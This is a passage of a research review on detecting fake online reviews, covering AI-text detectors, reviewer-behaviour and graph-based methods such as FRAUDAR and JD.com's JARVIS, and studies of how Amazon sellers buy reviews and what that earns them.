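Dedicated detectors are much better than chatbots at telling whether a machine wrote a text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on several kinds of writing, including Amazon and restaurant reviews. The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests study reveals* reports that the best detector, Pangram, made almost no errors on medium and long passages. On short passages, its error rates generally stayed below 1%, although it missed 2% of the restaurant reviews written by Google's Gemini 2.0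 Flash.

Results depend heavily on the detector. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) reports that open-source detection mislabelled up to 78% of human text as AI-written. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business notes that all three commercial detectors were less accurate on passages under 50 words. Most Amazon reviews are shorter than that, if Meng and colleagues' sample is typical.

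A later test of Pangram and a rival detector, GPTZero, used texts closer to what an assistant retrieves from the web. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources that AI search engines cite, ran both detectors on 200 human texts and 200 by recent models, including Reddit posts and news articles. Neither made a mistake, but with only 200 texts of each kind, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The AI texts were also unedited, whereas a seller can rewrite an AI-generated review before posting it.

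*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on academic abstracts rewritten by Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" service that makes machine text look human. Each detector missed more than 96% of the AI text. A purifier seller could use the same service on fake reviews, though the results for abstracts may not hold for reviews.

Other kinds of rewriting lower detectors' scores less. In *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025), automatically paraphrasing the test texts lowered three detectors' scores by 0.3 to 5 points. But *DetectRL-X* (2026) tested a simple detector that relies on how predictable the words are, and found that it averaged an F1 of at most 33% on paraphrased text in eight languages. So a detector's score on unedited text is a poor guide to how well it will detect fake reviews that a seller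 has rewritten.

*A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) points out that new models appear too quickly for anyone to collect training reviews from each one. A detector therefore has to recognise reviews from models it has never seen. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked at the research on AI-written reviews and found no conclusive evidence that features of the text can identify them systematically. The studies disagree partly because they use different data and labels, and many of their fake reviews were produced in the laboratory.

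### AI-written and fake are different things

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not reliably identify fake reviews. It would miss every fake in Ott's collection, because people wrote them all, and it would flag a true complaint about a noisy purifier if a customer with poor English had asked ChatGPT to write it.

Honest use of AI in reviews may well be common. Knight, Bart and Yang (2025), in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, tracked how individual reviewers' writing changed on Yelp and Amazon, so some of the AI use they detected came from people who already posted reviews. Readers thought less of these people's reviews when they used AI. Bazaarvoice's *Research*, a survey, concludes that consumers use AI to edit their reviews, not to ghostwrite them. However, Bazaarvoice collects and distributes reviews for retailers, so it has a commercial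 interest in that finding, and people who let AI write the whole review may not admit it.

Detectors often flag human writing that a language model has lightly edited. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram flagged 64–80% of human abstracts edited this way, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. Jabarian and Imas also warn that permitted help, such as grammar correction, can be hard to distinguish from other uses of AI.

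Suppose, as an invented example, that 14.3% of purifier reviews are fake, and that 60% of the fakers and 10% of the honest customers use AI to write their reviews. A detector that identified AI-written text perfectly would flag about 86 fake and 86 honest reviews in every 1,000, so half its flags would fall on honest customers. If 30% of honest customers used AI, three quarters of its flags would fall on them. The detector would also miss every fake written by a person.

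In *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, Pangram reports running its detector on a sample of about 30,000 reviews of 500 bestselling products and flagging 909 as AI-generated. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human reviews, almost 300 of these flags would be false. In a companion article, Pangram reports that 93% of the flagged reviews had Amazon's "Verified Purchase" badge. Some of these buyers may have been working for a seller, but many could be ordinary customers who wanted help with the writing.

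The companion article also says that leaving AI-generated reviews is illegal under US federal law. This overstates the law, because the FTC rule does not forbid real customers from using a chatbot to help them describe their experience truthfully.

Lerman and colleagues tried to measure AI's effect without classifying any text. Using 13.8 million reviews from the review site Trustpilot, they compared verified reviews, which have a confirmed purchase or experience, with unverified ones in the days around OpenAI's price cuts and model releases. After these events, unverified reviews became slightly more negative relative to verified ones, mainly after new models came out. Lerman and colleagues think firms may be using AI to attack their competitors. They also note that Trustpilot may be better at removing fake praise than fake criticism, which would keep the praise out of their data. Unhappy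 customers can also use a new model to write honest complaints, so the shift doesn't show that the reviews were fake.

### What an assistant can learn from the words

An assistant always has the text of a review it retrieves, but often has no record of the account that posted it. Text is also the evidence that sellers can now change most easily. When Ott and colleagues did their study, a person needed several minutes to write a convincing fake, and a simple program could still find traces of fakery in it. Now a seller can ask a model for forty different reviews with plausible room sizes and a few typos, run each one through a commercial detector, and rewrite any that it flags, so that the assistant sees only the versions that passed.

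Evidence about the reviewer helps to identify fake reviews even when the text is well written. On Mukherjee's Yelp data, adding reviewers' behaviour to the words raised accuracy to 86%. In *TH-GNN*, Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026) tested detectors on reviews written by AI agents. The best text-only detector scored about 11 F1 points lower than one that also used timing and the links between accounts.

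An assistant can still use the text to check particular claims. A review that praises a steam setting the purifier doesn't have is probably about another product, and the same errors in several reviews can point to a common source. But a few sentences of competent, specific praise contain no such mistakes, and the assistant can't tell from them whether the writer ever owned the purifier.

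## Platform-record studies: reviewer behaviour, timing and networks

A review site records which account posted each review, when, how many stars it gave and what else that account has reviewed. A seller who hires the same people to review every product leaves a pattern in these records, even if the fake reviews read like honest ones. Researchers who look for such patterns still need some reviews or sellers they already know to be fake, and the value of their results depends heavily on where they got those labels.

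### Copied reviews as stand-ins for fakes

Jindal and Liu (2008), in *Opinion Spam and Analysis*, collected 5.8 million Amazon reviews by 2.1 million reviewers. They could not reliably identify fakes by reading, so they looked for duplicates. They called two reviews duplicates if at least 90% of all the pairs of neighbouring words in the two reviews appeared in both. They ignored repeats by one account on one product, because a customer can submit a review twice by accident. That left about 55,000 suspicious reviews.

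For manufactured goods such as electronics, they had 4,488 duplicates and 218,514 other reviews. They trained a model to tell the duplicates from the rest using 36 features, including the review's length and star rating, the reviewer's habits, and the product's price and sales rank. The model's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.78. This is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen honest review, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With text features alone, the AUC was only 0.63.

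Because a simple comparison can find copied reviews, Jindal and Liu tested whether their model for detecting them could also find fakes that nobody had copied. They had no labels for those fakes, so they ranked the remaining reviews by the model's score and checked whether the ones with suspicious ratings came out near the top. Among reviews by people who had reviewed a brand several times and always rated it more than a star below the average, 44% ranked in the top tenth, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Reviews more than a star above the average ranked near the top less often than chance would predict, and Jindal and Liu inferred that people seldom fake those.

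Another possible explanation is the labels. About 95% of the duplicates in the training data came from reviewers who posted the same text on different products. A model trained on these duplicates learns to recognise such reviewers, who may have little in common with someone a seller pays to praise one purifier. This could also explain why 69% of the reviews by Amazon's 100 top-ranked reviewers landed in the model's top tenth. Jindal and Liu took that as a sign that top reviewers are less trustworthy, but enthusiasts who write thousands of reviews, paid or not, may share many habits with people who reuse their own text.

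In their data, 68% of reviewers had written only one review and only 8% had written five or more, which limits any method that relies on a reviewer's history.

### Five habits of filtered reviewers

Yelp's filter gave researchers a larger and more varied set of suspected fakes. Mukherjee and colleagues, whose word classifier was right only 68% of the time on Yelp's restaurant reviews, also compared reviewers on five habits. They called anyone with a filtered review in their data a spammer, which gave them 8,033 spammers and 32,684 other reviewers.

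| Habit | Authors of filtered reviews | Other reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Most reviews posted in one day | 75% posted six or more | 90% posted three or fewer |
| Share of ratings with four or five stars | Above 80% for 85% of them | Widely spread |
| Average length of a review | Mostly under 135 words | Over 200 words for 92% of them |
| Average distance from other people's ratings | 2.5 stars or more for 80% of them | Mostly under 0.6 stars |
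| Greatest similarity between two of their own reviews (0 to 1) | Above 0.3 for 70% of them | At most 0.18 for 70% of them |

The figures for positive ratings and for distance from the average are hard to reconcile. An account that gives mostly four or five stars can differ from other reviewers by 2.5 stars only if it mostly praises places they rate very badly. Fake praise may well go to bad restaurants, but it would be surprising if most filtered reviewers wrote only about those.

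A classifier that used only these five habits was 83% accurate on equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered reviews. Adding word pairs raised accuracy to 86% for restaurants and 85% for hotels. Removing any one habit lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 5 percentage points.

The combined restaurant classifier did better than the one that used only words. It caught 87% of the filtered reviews and, judging by its published precision, wrongly flagged about 17% of the others. Suppose 14.3% of reviews were fake, which is the share Yelp actually filtered, and an assistant dropped every review the combined classifier flagged. Fakes would then make up about 2.5% of the reviews the assistant read, compared with 6% using the word classifier, and it would lose a sixth of the honest reviews instead of 44%. Slightly more than half of the reviews flagged by the combined classifier would still be honest.

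These calculations treat Yelp's filter as always right. That assumption affects behavioural results more than text results, because the filter itself probably relies on behaviour, as Mukherjee and colleagues conclude from their results. If Yelp filtered everyone who posted short reviews in quick succession, a classifier that knew the length and timing of each review could reproduce the filter almost perfectly, even if every filtered reviewer were honest. The 86% therefore measures how well an outsider can imitate Yelp's filter. The test counts a fake that got past Yelp as honest, so a better detector that caught it would be marked wrong.

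Mukherjee and colleagues sensibly left out friend counts and "useful" votes. A review that Yelp has hidden attracts fewer of both, so a classifier could have predicted Yelp's decisions from their effects. But they also treated the strong statistical link between the five habits and Yelp's decisions as evidence that the labels were trustworthy, even though the lunch-break filter would produce that link too. Their better argument is that Yelp had been filtering for years and would have stopped if it didn't help. The filter is therefore probably of some use, but it could still miss most of the careful fakes.

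### Bursts, and the trouble with a product launch

A campaign usually has a deadline, so its reviews tend to arrive together. Shehnepoor, Salehi and colleagues (2017), in *NetSpam*, turned this into two scores. The first applies to a reviewer whose first and last reviews are $L - F$ days apart, and the second to a review that appears $T - F$ days after a business's very first one:

$$1 - \frac{L-F}{28} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - \frac{T-F}{7}$$

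Longer gaps score zero. Shehnepoor and colleagues then round scores above 0.5 up to 1 and all others down to 0. In effect, they mark accounts that were active for less than two weeks, and reviews from a business's first three and a half days on the site. As printed, both formulas also give zero when the two dates coincide, so people who have written only one review are not marked for short activity, but neither is an account that posts thirty reviews in one day and then stops.

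Honest customers also create bursts. If a purifier launches on Monday and a thousand people buy it, many will review it that same week, and the early-review score will flag them all. A discount or a mention on television can do the same for an older product. If 5% of purifiers have a campaign and 10% of the others get a burst from a launch, a sale or publicity, most bursts will come from honest customers, even if every campaign causes one. Timing alone also can't separate customers from hired reviewers when a seller runs its campaign in launch week, when it most needs reviews.

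Reviewers' activity on other products helps distinguish coordinated reviews from a genuine burst after a launch. Fifteen customers who all bought a purifier at launch will mostly go on to buy different things. If the same fifteen accounts review an obscure garlic press together a month later, and then a phone case, a launch doesn't explain the overlap. A survey by Yu, Ren and colleagues (2022), *Graph Learning for Fake Review Detection*, describes a detector built on this pattern, called co-bursting, in which several fake reviewers are active on the same set of products within a short time. In *Opinion Spam Detection*, Danilchenko, Segal and Vilenchik (2022) used a related idea, which they credit to earlier work by Fei and colleagues. One version of their method connects two reviewers only if both reviewed the same product within seven days of each other.

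### Guilt by association

Connections like these form a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by links. In the most common version, each reviewer and each product is a node, and each review links a reviewer to a product. An account with only one review looks unremarkable by itself, but its position in the graph may still be revealing if forty accounts with bad records praised the same product.

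Belief propagation is one way to pass suspicion along the links. Danilchenko and colleagues describe how it came to be used to detect review fraud. Akoglu, Chandy and Faloutsos introduced it in 2013 with FraudEagle, which used only the graph and whether each review was favourable. In 2015, Rayana and Akoglu's SpEagle improved the results considerably by adding metadata, so that each node started with a level of suspicion based on features such as ratings and timing.

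Danilchenko and colleagues' own version is easier to follow because it directly links reviewers who have reviewed the same product. Each reviewer $i$ starts with a probability $a_i$ of being a spammer, and each link has a probability $p_{ij}$ that reviewers $i$ and $j$ are either both spammers or both honest. The probability of a complete labelling is proportional to the product of one factor per reviewer and one per link. The factor is $a_i$ for a reviewer labelled a spammer and $1 - a_i$ for one labelled honest, and $p_{ij}$ for a linked pair with the same label and $1 - p_{ij}$ for a pair with different labels. With $n$ reviewers there are $2^n$ possible labellings, far too many to check.

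The algorithm therefore works locally. In the first round, the message from reviewer $i$ to neighbour $j$ is the probability that $j$ is a spammer, judging only by $i$ and the link between them:

$$m_{i\to j} = a_i\,p_{ij} + (1-a_i)(1-p_{ij})$$

Suppose a neighbour of $j$ is 90% likely to be a spammer and the link is 80% likely to join people of the same kind. The message is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$, which multiplies the odds that $j$ is a spammer by 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8. If $j$ started at 20%, one such neighbour raises that to 42%, and two raise it to 67%. A neighbour who is 90% likely to be honest divides the odds by the same factor. In later rounds, each message also reflects the messages its sender has received from its other neighbours.

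This works well on a graph without loops, but review graphs contain many. Suspicion of one account raises suspicion of a second, then a third, and can return to the first and be counted as new evidence. The same double counting makes copied reviews look independent. In practice, programmers cap the number of rounds and accept an approximate answer.

The choice of links matters even more. In Danilchenko and colleagues' Chicago data from Yelp, 38,063 reviewers had about 24 million links, because everyone who reviewed a popular restaurant was linked to everyone else who did. Most of these links carry no information about fraud. In one experiment, they kept only a few links per reviewer and gave the algorithm the correct answer about whether each link joined reviewers of the same kind. With enough of these links, the AUC approached 1. When they instead predicted the answer from reviewers' features,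 using labels for at most 2.5% of reviewers, the AUC was 0.754. The algorithm can therefore be very effective, but it depends on accurate information about the links.

Yelp's filter supplied the labels here too. The SpEagle team helped collect these datasets, which many later studies also use, so much of the apparent progress in this field consists of imitating one company's filter more closely. The labelling is also harsher for reviewers than for reviews, because a single filtered review was enough to count someone as a spammer. In the Chicago data, Yelp had filtered 13% of the reviews, but 20% of the reviewers counted as spammers.

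### Blocks that are too dense

Algorithms can search the graph for fraud without any labels. In WESA's *CMU Developed Algorithm Detects Fake Twitter Accounts Yelp Reviews*, the computer scientist Christos Faloutsos uses Twitter followers as an example. Millions of people may follow the same few celebrities, but he calls it "near impossible to have 1,000 people follow exactly the same hundred targets". Faloutsos worked on FRAUDAR, an algorithm that searches for such groups.

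In its simplest form, the algorithm that Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016) present in *FRAUDAR* scores a group $S$ of reviewers and products by its density:

$$g(S) = \frac{\text{links inside } S}{\text{nodes in } S}$$

If a seller hires 20 accounts to review the same 5 purifiers, the accounts create 100 links among 25 nodes, a density of 4.0 links per node. If 100 ordinary customers write 200 reviews of 40 products, they create 200 links among 140 nodes, a density of only 1.4, even though they wrote twice as many reviews.

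One customer with one review of one product scores 0.5 when links are divided by nodes. Measuring the share of possible links that exist would give that pair 100%, the same as the hired accounts, while the customers would score 5%. A search for the highest score would then return millions of harmless pairs.

Checking every possible group would take far too long, so FRAUDAR starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the node that contributes least to the density, until nothing is left. It then returns the densest group it found along the way. If the two groups above made up the whole site, the density would start at 300/165, or about 1.8. The customers with one or two reviews would be removed first, and the density would reach 4.0 once only the hired accounts and their purifiers remained. Removing one more account would lower it to 95/24, just under 4. Hooi and colleagues prove that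 the returned group always has at least half the density of the densest group in the graph.

### Why reviews of bestsellers don't hide the block

Fake accounts often post about popular products to look normal, a tactic that Hooi and colleagues call camouflage. If each of the 20 accounts also reviews ten bestsellers, two thirds of their 300 reviews are about products they weren't paid to praise, and a detector that looks at each account's average behaviour might not flag them. But all 200 new links go to products outside the block, so the 20 accounts and 5 purifiers still have 100 links among 25 nodes, and their density is still 4.0. If all the accounts chose the same ten bestsellers, they would form an even denser block of 300 links among 35 nodes, though the algorithm would then also include ten innocent products.

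Bestsellers cause another problem because they share many honest customers. FRAUDAR therefore gives each link a weight of $1/\log(d+5)$, where $d$ is the number of reviews the product has. A review of a product with 20 reviews counts nearly three times as much as a review of one with 10,000. The weight has to depend on the product, not the account. If it depended on how much an account had posted, the account could camouflage its paid reviews by posting other reviews, because each additional review would reduce the weight of the paid ones.

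A seller can lower the block's density by using more accounts. If 100 accounts write one purifier review each, the same 100 reviews have a density of 100/105, or 0.95, which is below that of the ordinary customers. Hiding the campaign this way takes five times as many accounts, which gives some protection where accounts are expensive. But Liu, Hooi and Faloutsos (2017) note in *Fraud Detection using Graph Topology and Temporal Spikes* that fraudsters buy large pools of fake accounts to make their attacks less obvious. They add that searches for the highest average density tend to include innocent nodes.

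Honest reviewers can also form dense blocks. If the 25 members of a reading group all review the same 12 novels, they create 300 links among 37 nodes. That is a density of 8.1, twice that of the hired purifier reviewers. Anyone acting on a dense block therefore first needs other evidence to tell a hired group from a reading group. A sparser fraudulent block may also go unnoticed because the search finds the reading group first.

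Hooi and colleagues tested the algorithm by adding 200 fake accounts and 200 fake products to a sample of Amazon's review graph that had 2,000 of each. They tried it without camouflage, with two kinds of camouflage, and with hijacked accounts that had real customers' histories. In all four cases, its F1 score in finding the fake accounts passed 0.95 once those accounts had each reviewed an average of at least 4% of the fake products. At 4%, the graph would contain about 1,600 fake reviews and only about 2,400 real ones, so the campaign would make up 40% of all reviews. A campaign that large is much easier to find than one purifier seller's.

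Their guarantee is more useful on some sites than others. On TripAdvisor's graph, they calculate that 50 accounts promoting 100 businesses would have to stay below 2% density, or about two reviews per account, to be safe from detection. The calculation assumes that at least half of each promoted business's reviews are fake, so it doesn't cover a popular purifier whose maker buys a few dozen extra reviews.

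The largest real test used Twitter followers instead of reviews. Among 41.7 million users, FRAUDAR found 4,031 accounts following a group of 4,313, with 68% of the possible links present. Hooi and colleagues checked a random sample by hand, without knowing which accounts the algorithm had picked. They judged 57% of the followers and 40% of the accounts they followed to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of accounts with similar follower counts and 12% of accounts chosen at random. The block clearly had a higher share of suspicious accounts than either comparison group, but the check did not confirm fraud for about half of the accounts in it.

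### Sellers caught buying reviews

In *Detecting fake-review buyers using network structure*, He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022) got much better labels by watching sellers buy reviews. Amazon sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups, usually by refunding the product's price after a five-star review appeared. Each week from October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants recorded a random sample of the products on offer, about 1,500 in total. For comparison, the researchers chose 2,714 competing products that appeared most often in the same search results.

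These labels apply to products, not individual reviews. A product in the groups almost certainly had some fake reviews, but may also have had honest ones. The labels don't depend on a filter's classifications or on any feature the detector later used.

He and colleagues linked two products whenever they had reviewers in common, then calculated four numbers for each product. One was how many reviewers it shared with other products, and two measured how well connected its neighbours were. The last was the clustering coefficient, the share of a product's pairs of neighbours that also have reviewers in common. If a purifier shares reviewers with four other products, those four form six pairs. If five of the pairs share reviewers, the coefficient is 5/6. Ordinary products draw their reviewers from millions of Amazon customers, so their neighbours seldom overlap this much, but sellers who recruit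 in the same Facebook groups keep hiring the same people.

They trained a classifier on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest.

| Features used | AUC | Review buyers caught | Competitors wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four network features | 0.890 | 80% | 16% |
| Two strongest network features | 0.879 | 79% | 17% |
| Ratings, timing and other metadata | 0.874 | 75% | 14% |
| Words | 0.857 | 56% | 7% |
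| Images | 0.592 | 34% | 21% |
| Everything | 0.932 | 83% | 12% |

Two numbers about a product's place in the network did slightly better than a long list of facts about its ratings and timing. But the word classifier flagged far fewer innocent competitors, so He et al. are wrong to say that network features won on every measure. Network features were also only slightly more accurate overall than metadata (82% against 81%). The stronger argument for network features is that they are hard to fake. A seller can space out its reviews or ask for different wording, but to look unconnected it would have to find reviewers who don't work for other sellers.

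The classifier that used all the features was 86% accurate, but the published rates imply that about 43% of the test products were review buyers. If only 5% of products on a site bought reviews, the same classifier would flag about 42 buyers and 113 other products in every 1,000, so only 27% of its flags would be right. Some apparent false positives might be real buyers, because the research assistants could have missed a competitor's purchases. But all the known buyers came from the same Facebook groups, so they probably shared more reviewers with each other than buyers from across Amazon would. A seller who recruits through a private mailing list might not cluster with them.

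He and colleagues also tried the method without labels on Amazon's Home & Kitchen category, which had about 65,000 products and 11 million reviews. They sorted the products into 20 groups by network features and metadata. Two of the groups held only 3.4% of the products but about 70% of the suspected review buyers, and in one of them 83% of the products were suspects. But the suspects were the products that their own classifier had flagged using the same features as the sorting. UCLA Anderson Review describes this step as confirming that many of the products were likely review buyers, which overstates the result. Because the two methods used the same evidence, their agreement would look much the same if both were wrong about a product for the same reason.

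In the Facebook groups, He and colleagues saw sellers buy only positive reviews. Attacking a rival costs more, since the attacker must buy the rival's product and shares the benefit with every other competitor. The trade in positive reviews is hard to reconcile with Jindal and Liu's inference, drawn from copied reviews, that people seldom fake unusually positive ones. Amazon may have changed between 2006 and 2019, but copied reviews were probably also a poor guide to bought ones. Where most products already have high average ratings, a bought five-star review hardly stands out.

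He and colleagues recommend that Amazon respond to a suspicious product by lowering it in search results instead of banning the seller. Some flags will be wrong, and a ban would give sellers a reason to buy fake reviews for their rivals. A demotion could cancel the benefit of buying reviews without ruining an innocent seller.

Two of the same researchers have since applied the method from outside the platform, using only public data. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026) recovered 92.2% of the reviewers whom observers had independently seen taking part in recruitment. Of the 100 review bursts that the method ranked as most suspicious, 87 matched products that sellers had promoted in the Facebook groups. This is strong evidence that bursts are much more informative when combined with network data. However, the 87% applies only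 to the most suspicious bursts, and the 92.2% is recall, so it doesn't measure how many honest reviewers the method also picks up.

Overgoor and colleagues estimate that, in a 2023 collection of Amazon reviews, about one in eight five-star reviews from verified purchases belonged to a structure that looks like coordinated recruitment. Some of those reviews may come from honest customers who happened to buy the same products, so the estimate is not a count of fake reviews. It suggests that a "Verified Purchase" badge is weak protection, since recruited reviewers buy the product.

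### Learning the pattern from the graph

A graph neural network learns its rule from labelled examples, whereas FRAUDAR and belief propagation follow rules that a person wrote. Each reviewer, review and product is a node that starts with a list of numbers describing it. In every round, the network combines each node's list with those of its neighbours, using weights that it adjusts during training. After two or three rounds, the numbers for a purifier review also reflect its author, the author's other reviews and the other people who reviewed the purifier.

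Yu and colleagues describe several of these systems. One, GAS, looks for spam on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. It combines a graph of users, items and comments with a separate graph of comments, so it can compare a comment with its immediate context and with similar comments elsewhere on the site. Many of the datasets behind such systems belong to companies and aren't public, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Yu and colleagues also cite evidence that fake-review detectors get worse over time and need frequent retraining.

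More complex models have not always performed better. Danilchenko and colleagues report that GraphConsis, a graph neural network, reached an AUC of 0.742 on the Chicago data after training on labels for 80% of it. Their own method, which combines belief propagation with simpler machine learning, reached 0.754 with labels for 2.5%. The difference is small, and both figures again measure agreement with Yelp's filter, but a site that has to check accounts by hand would need to label only 1,000 of them instead of 30,000.

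### JARVIS at JD.com

Companies rarely publish how their review filters work, but *JARVIS* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the system of that name, which the Chinese online retailer JD.com uses to investigate suspicious reviews. In the first of three steps, the system takes a review, for example of an air purifier, and retrieves the 25 most similar reviews from the past 30 days. It compares meaning and exact wording, and also photographs, because sellers sometimes reuse images or templates.

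It then builds a small graph linking these reviews to the accounts that posted them, the devices and internet addresses those accounts used, and other reviews from the same sources at around the same time. The graph would show, for example, that five customers who praised the purifier in quite different words had all logged in from one phone.

Finally, a language model prompted to act as a senior fraud auditor reads this evidence and checks whether the shared accounts and devices suggest collusion and whether the reviews are unnaturally similar in style. It produces a risk score, a verdict and a chain of evidence. The system acts automatically on high-risk reviews and sends medium-risk ones to staff with the model's reasoning. None of this requires training on labelled fakes.

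In a test on 300,000 reviews from 15 product categories, JARVIS had a precision of 98.8% and a recall of 90.1%, compared with 95.3% and 83.0% for JD's existing system. JARVIS therefore missed about 10% of the fake reviews, while the existing system missed 17%. Lu and colleagues also retrained published methods on the same data. GAS reached 91.7% precision and 69.2% recall. The method of He and colleagues reached 80.3% precision and 81.5% recall, but they had designed it to find products whose sellers buy reviews, not individual fake reviews.

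Lu and colleagues don't explain how they decided which of the 300,000 reviews were fake. If the labels came from JD's earlier filters or from staff who relied on them, the test has some of the same circularity as the Yelp studies. They also don't give the share of fakes in the data, so it isn't clear how the 98.8% precision would change on ordinary reviews.

The results from actual use are more informative in some ways. JD adds more than 1.5 million new reviews to the system's database every day. In a live comparison with the old system, JARVIS flagged 27% more fakes, its precision on manual checking was 2.2% higher, and the average check took staff 75% less time. Staff judged the model's verdict correct and its evidence convincing in 96.4% of cases. But a well-argued explanation can persuade busy staff to accept a wrong verdict, so a fairer test would have some of them judge the same reviews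 without seeing the explanation. The share of all fakes that JD now catches can't be calculated from the 27% increase, because nobody knows how many fakes there are.

To save computing power, JD runs the full investigation only when its review statistics look unusual or someone requests a check. A slow campaign that adds two purifier reviews a week might never trigger it. Even if it did, the search for similar reviews would miss most of the campaign's earlier ones because of the 30-day window.

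Lu and colleagues also removed parts of the graph to see which mattered most. Accuracy fell when they removed the similar reviews, but it fell more when they removed the accounts, devices, internet addresses and products that connected the reviews. To make forty fake reviews appear to come from unconnected customers, a seller would need separate accounts, phones and internet connections.

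## Market and field studies: how sellers buy reviews and adapt to detection

Most tests of review detectors rely on guesses about which reviews are fake. Some economists have avoided guessing by watching sellers buy reviews, or by comparing a site where faking is easy with one where it is hard. Their studies also address whether the fraud is profitable, which a detector's accuracy can't show.

In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) tracked about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers in private Facebook groups. The same market supplied labels for the network detector of He and colleagues. A later and fuller version of this joint work is a chapter in He's dissertation, *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (2023).

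### What a bought review costs

In 2020 the researchers found about 23 active groups on a typical day. Each group averaged 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews a day, although some sellers and reviewers appeared in several groups. Sellers refunded recruits through PayPal and, for about 15% of the products, added cash, on average $6.24.

The seller gets most of the purchase price back from Amazon, so the main expense is making the product. Let $\lambda$ be the seller's gross margin (the share of the price left after production costs), $c$ Amazon's commission, $\tau$ the sales tax and $F$ the PayPal fee. If the seller adds no cash, the number of extra honest sales that pays for one fake review is

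$$Q = \frac{1-\lambda+\tau+F+c}{\lambda-c}$$

The researchers put tax at 6.56% and the PayPal fee at 2.9%. Suppose an air purifier sells for $100, costs $60 to make, and carries a 15% commission. A fake review costs the seller about $84 and an honest sale earns $25, so the seller breaks even after 3.4 extra sales. If the seller offered a better-built purifier that cost $75 to make at the same price, breaking even would take about ten extra sales. Fake reviews are therefore a better investment for sellers who spend less on making the product, at least until customers start to complain.

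### What sellers got for their money

After sellers began recruiting reviewers, their products received roughly twice as many reviews each week. The average weekly rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, then fell back within two to four weeks. Products also moved up in Amazon's search results, and estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20.

These averages don't show that buying reviews was profitable. The products had been getting about six reviews a week, so a doubling means roughly six more, and every recruit had to buy the product. Those purchases could account for the whole rise of four units, although the sales figures cover only part of the sample. Sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising at about the same time.

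In mid-March 2020 Amazon deleted an unusually large number of reviews without its normal delay, which happened to give the researchers a better comparison. Sellers who had just started recruiting paid reviewers got hardly any lasting increase in reviews, while sellers who recruited in other months kept their increase for a while. The recruits presumably bought the product in both cases, so comparing the two groups comes closer to separating the effect of the reviews from the effect of the purchases.

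The researchers matched products on age, ratings and number of reviews, then compared 48 unlucky products with 987 others. The unlucky products fell in Amazon's sales ranking, with their rank numbers rising by about 22%. The other products sold better, with rank numbers 31% lower than those of the unlucky products.

Fake reviews probably do raise sales, but the 31% figure is rough because the purge happened in March 2020, when lockdowns were changing what Americans bought. All the products affected by the purge had begun their campaigns within about three weeks of each other. The analysis removes changes that affected every product equally, but not changes that differed between products, such as a surge in demand for humidifiers and a slump in demand for suitcases. The researchers also tested false purge dates and found no effect, which is reassuring about the method in general but less so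 about that month.

### After the buying stopped

Sales began to fall soon after the last recruiting post. Ratings ended up lower than before the campaign, and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. Among products listed for less than 60 days, more than a fifth of new ratings were one-star two months later. These results suggest that the campaigns were not introducing shoppers to good products that lacked a reputation, because honest praise should then have kept sales going.

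Part of that 70% may arise because bought reviews no longer dilute the complaints. If a purifier normally gets ten reviews a week and one is a one-star complaint, ten bought five-star reviews a week cut the share of complaints from 10% to 5%. When the buying stops, the share doubles to 10%, even if the purifier hasn't changed. Dilution less easily explains why ratings fell below their starting level, unless earlier campaigns had already inflated that level, which the researchers acknowledge is possible.

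They also trained a word classifier to tell one-star reviews written before a campaign from those written after it. The version whose word lists they published was 61% accurate. The later complaints used words like "broke" and "waste money", which the researchers took as evidence that buyers felt deceived. But the words that marked the earlier complaints included "duvet", "earplug" and "milk frother", so the classifier may partly have learned which products were in each group.

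Dellarocas's theory left open whether good or bad products attract more manipulation. The Amazon evidence suggests that bad products do, among cheap goods from little-known sellers. The evidence that these products were worse than their ratings implied is more direct than the evidence that they were worse than competing products without purchased reviews.

Most sellers who bought reviews were promoting established products. Only 94 of the products were in their first month on Amazon. The median product already had 45 reviews and a rating of 4.5 stars, slightly higher than its competitors' ratings, and its sales had typically been falling for several weeks before the first recruiting post. An assistant that flags only new products with perfect scores would miss most of these.

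### What Amazon removed, and how late

Amazon eventually deleted an average of 43% of the reviews on products whose sellers had recruited fake reviewers, compared with 23% on competing products. The difference suggests that Amazon targeted roughly the right products. But nobody knows how many of the reviews were fake, so the 43% doesn't show what share of the fakes Amazon caught. The 23% could reflect undiscovered fraud among competitors, mistaken deletions, or both.

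Half of the reviews Amazon deleted had stayed up for at least 53 days, and the average was over 100 days, while the median recruiting campaign lasted six. He's dissertation also reports that products whose sellers had recruited reviewers kept most of their improved search position for two months after recruiting ended, even as sales fell, so Amazon was apparently not demoting them. A shopper's assistant that read the reviews in the third week would usually have read the fakes too, and one that relied on a saved copy of the page could still read them after Amazon deleted them.

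### A booking as the price of a review

About 98% of the reviews that Amazon deleted carried a "Verified Purchase" label, so the label hardly helps identify fake reviews on the site. Requiring a purchase might still prevent some fraud.

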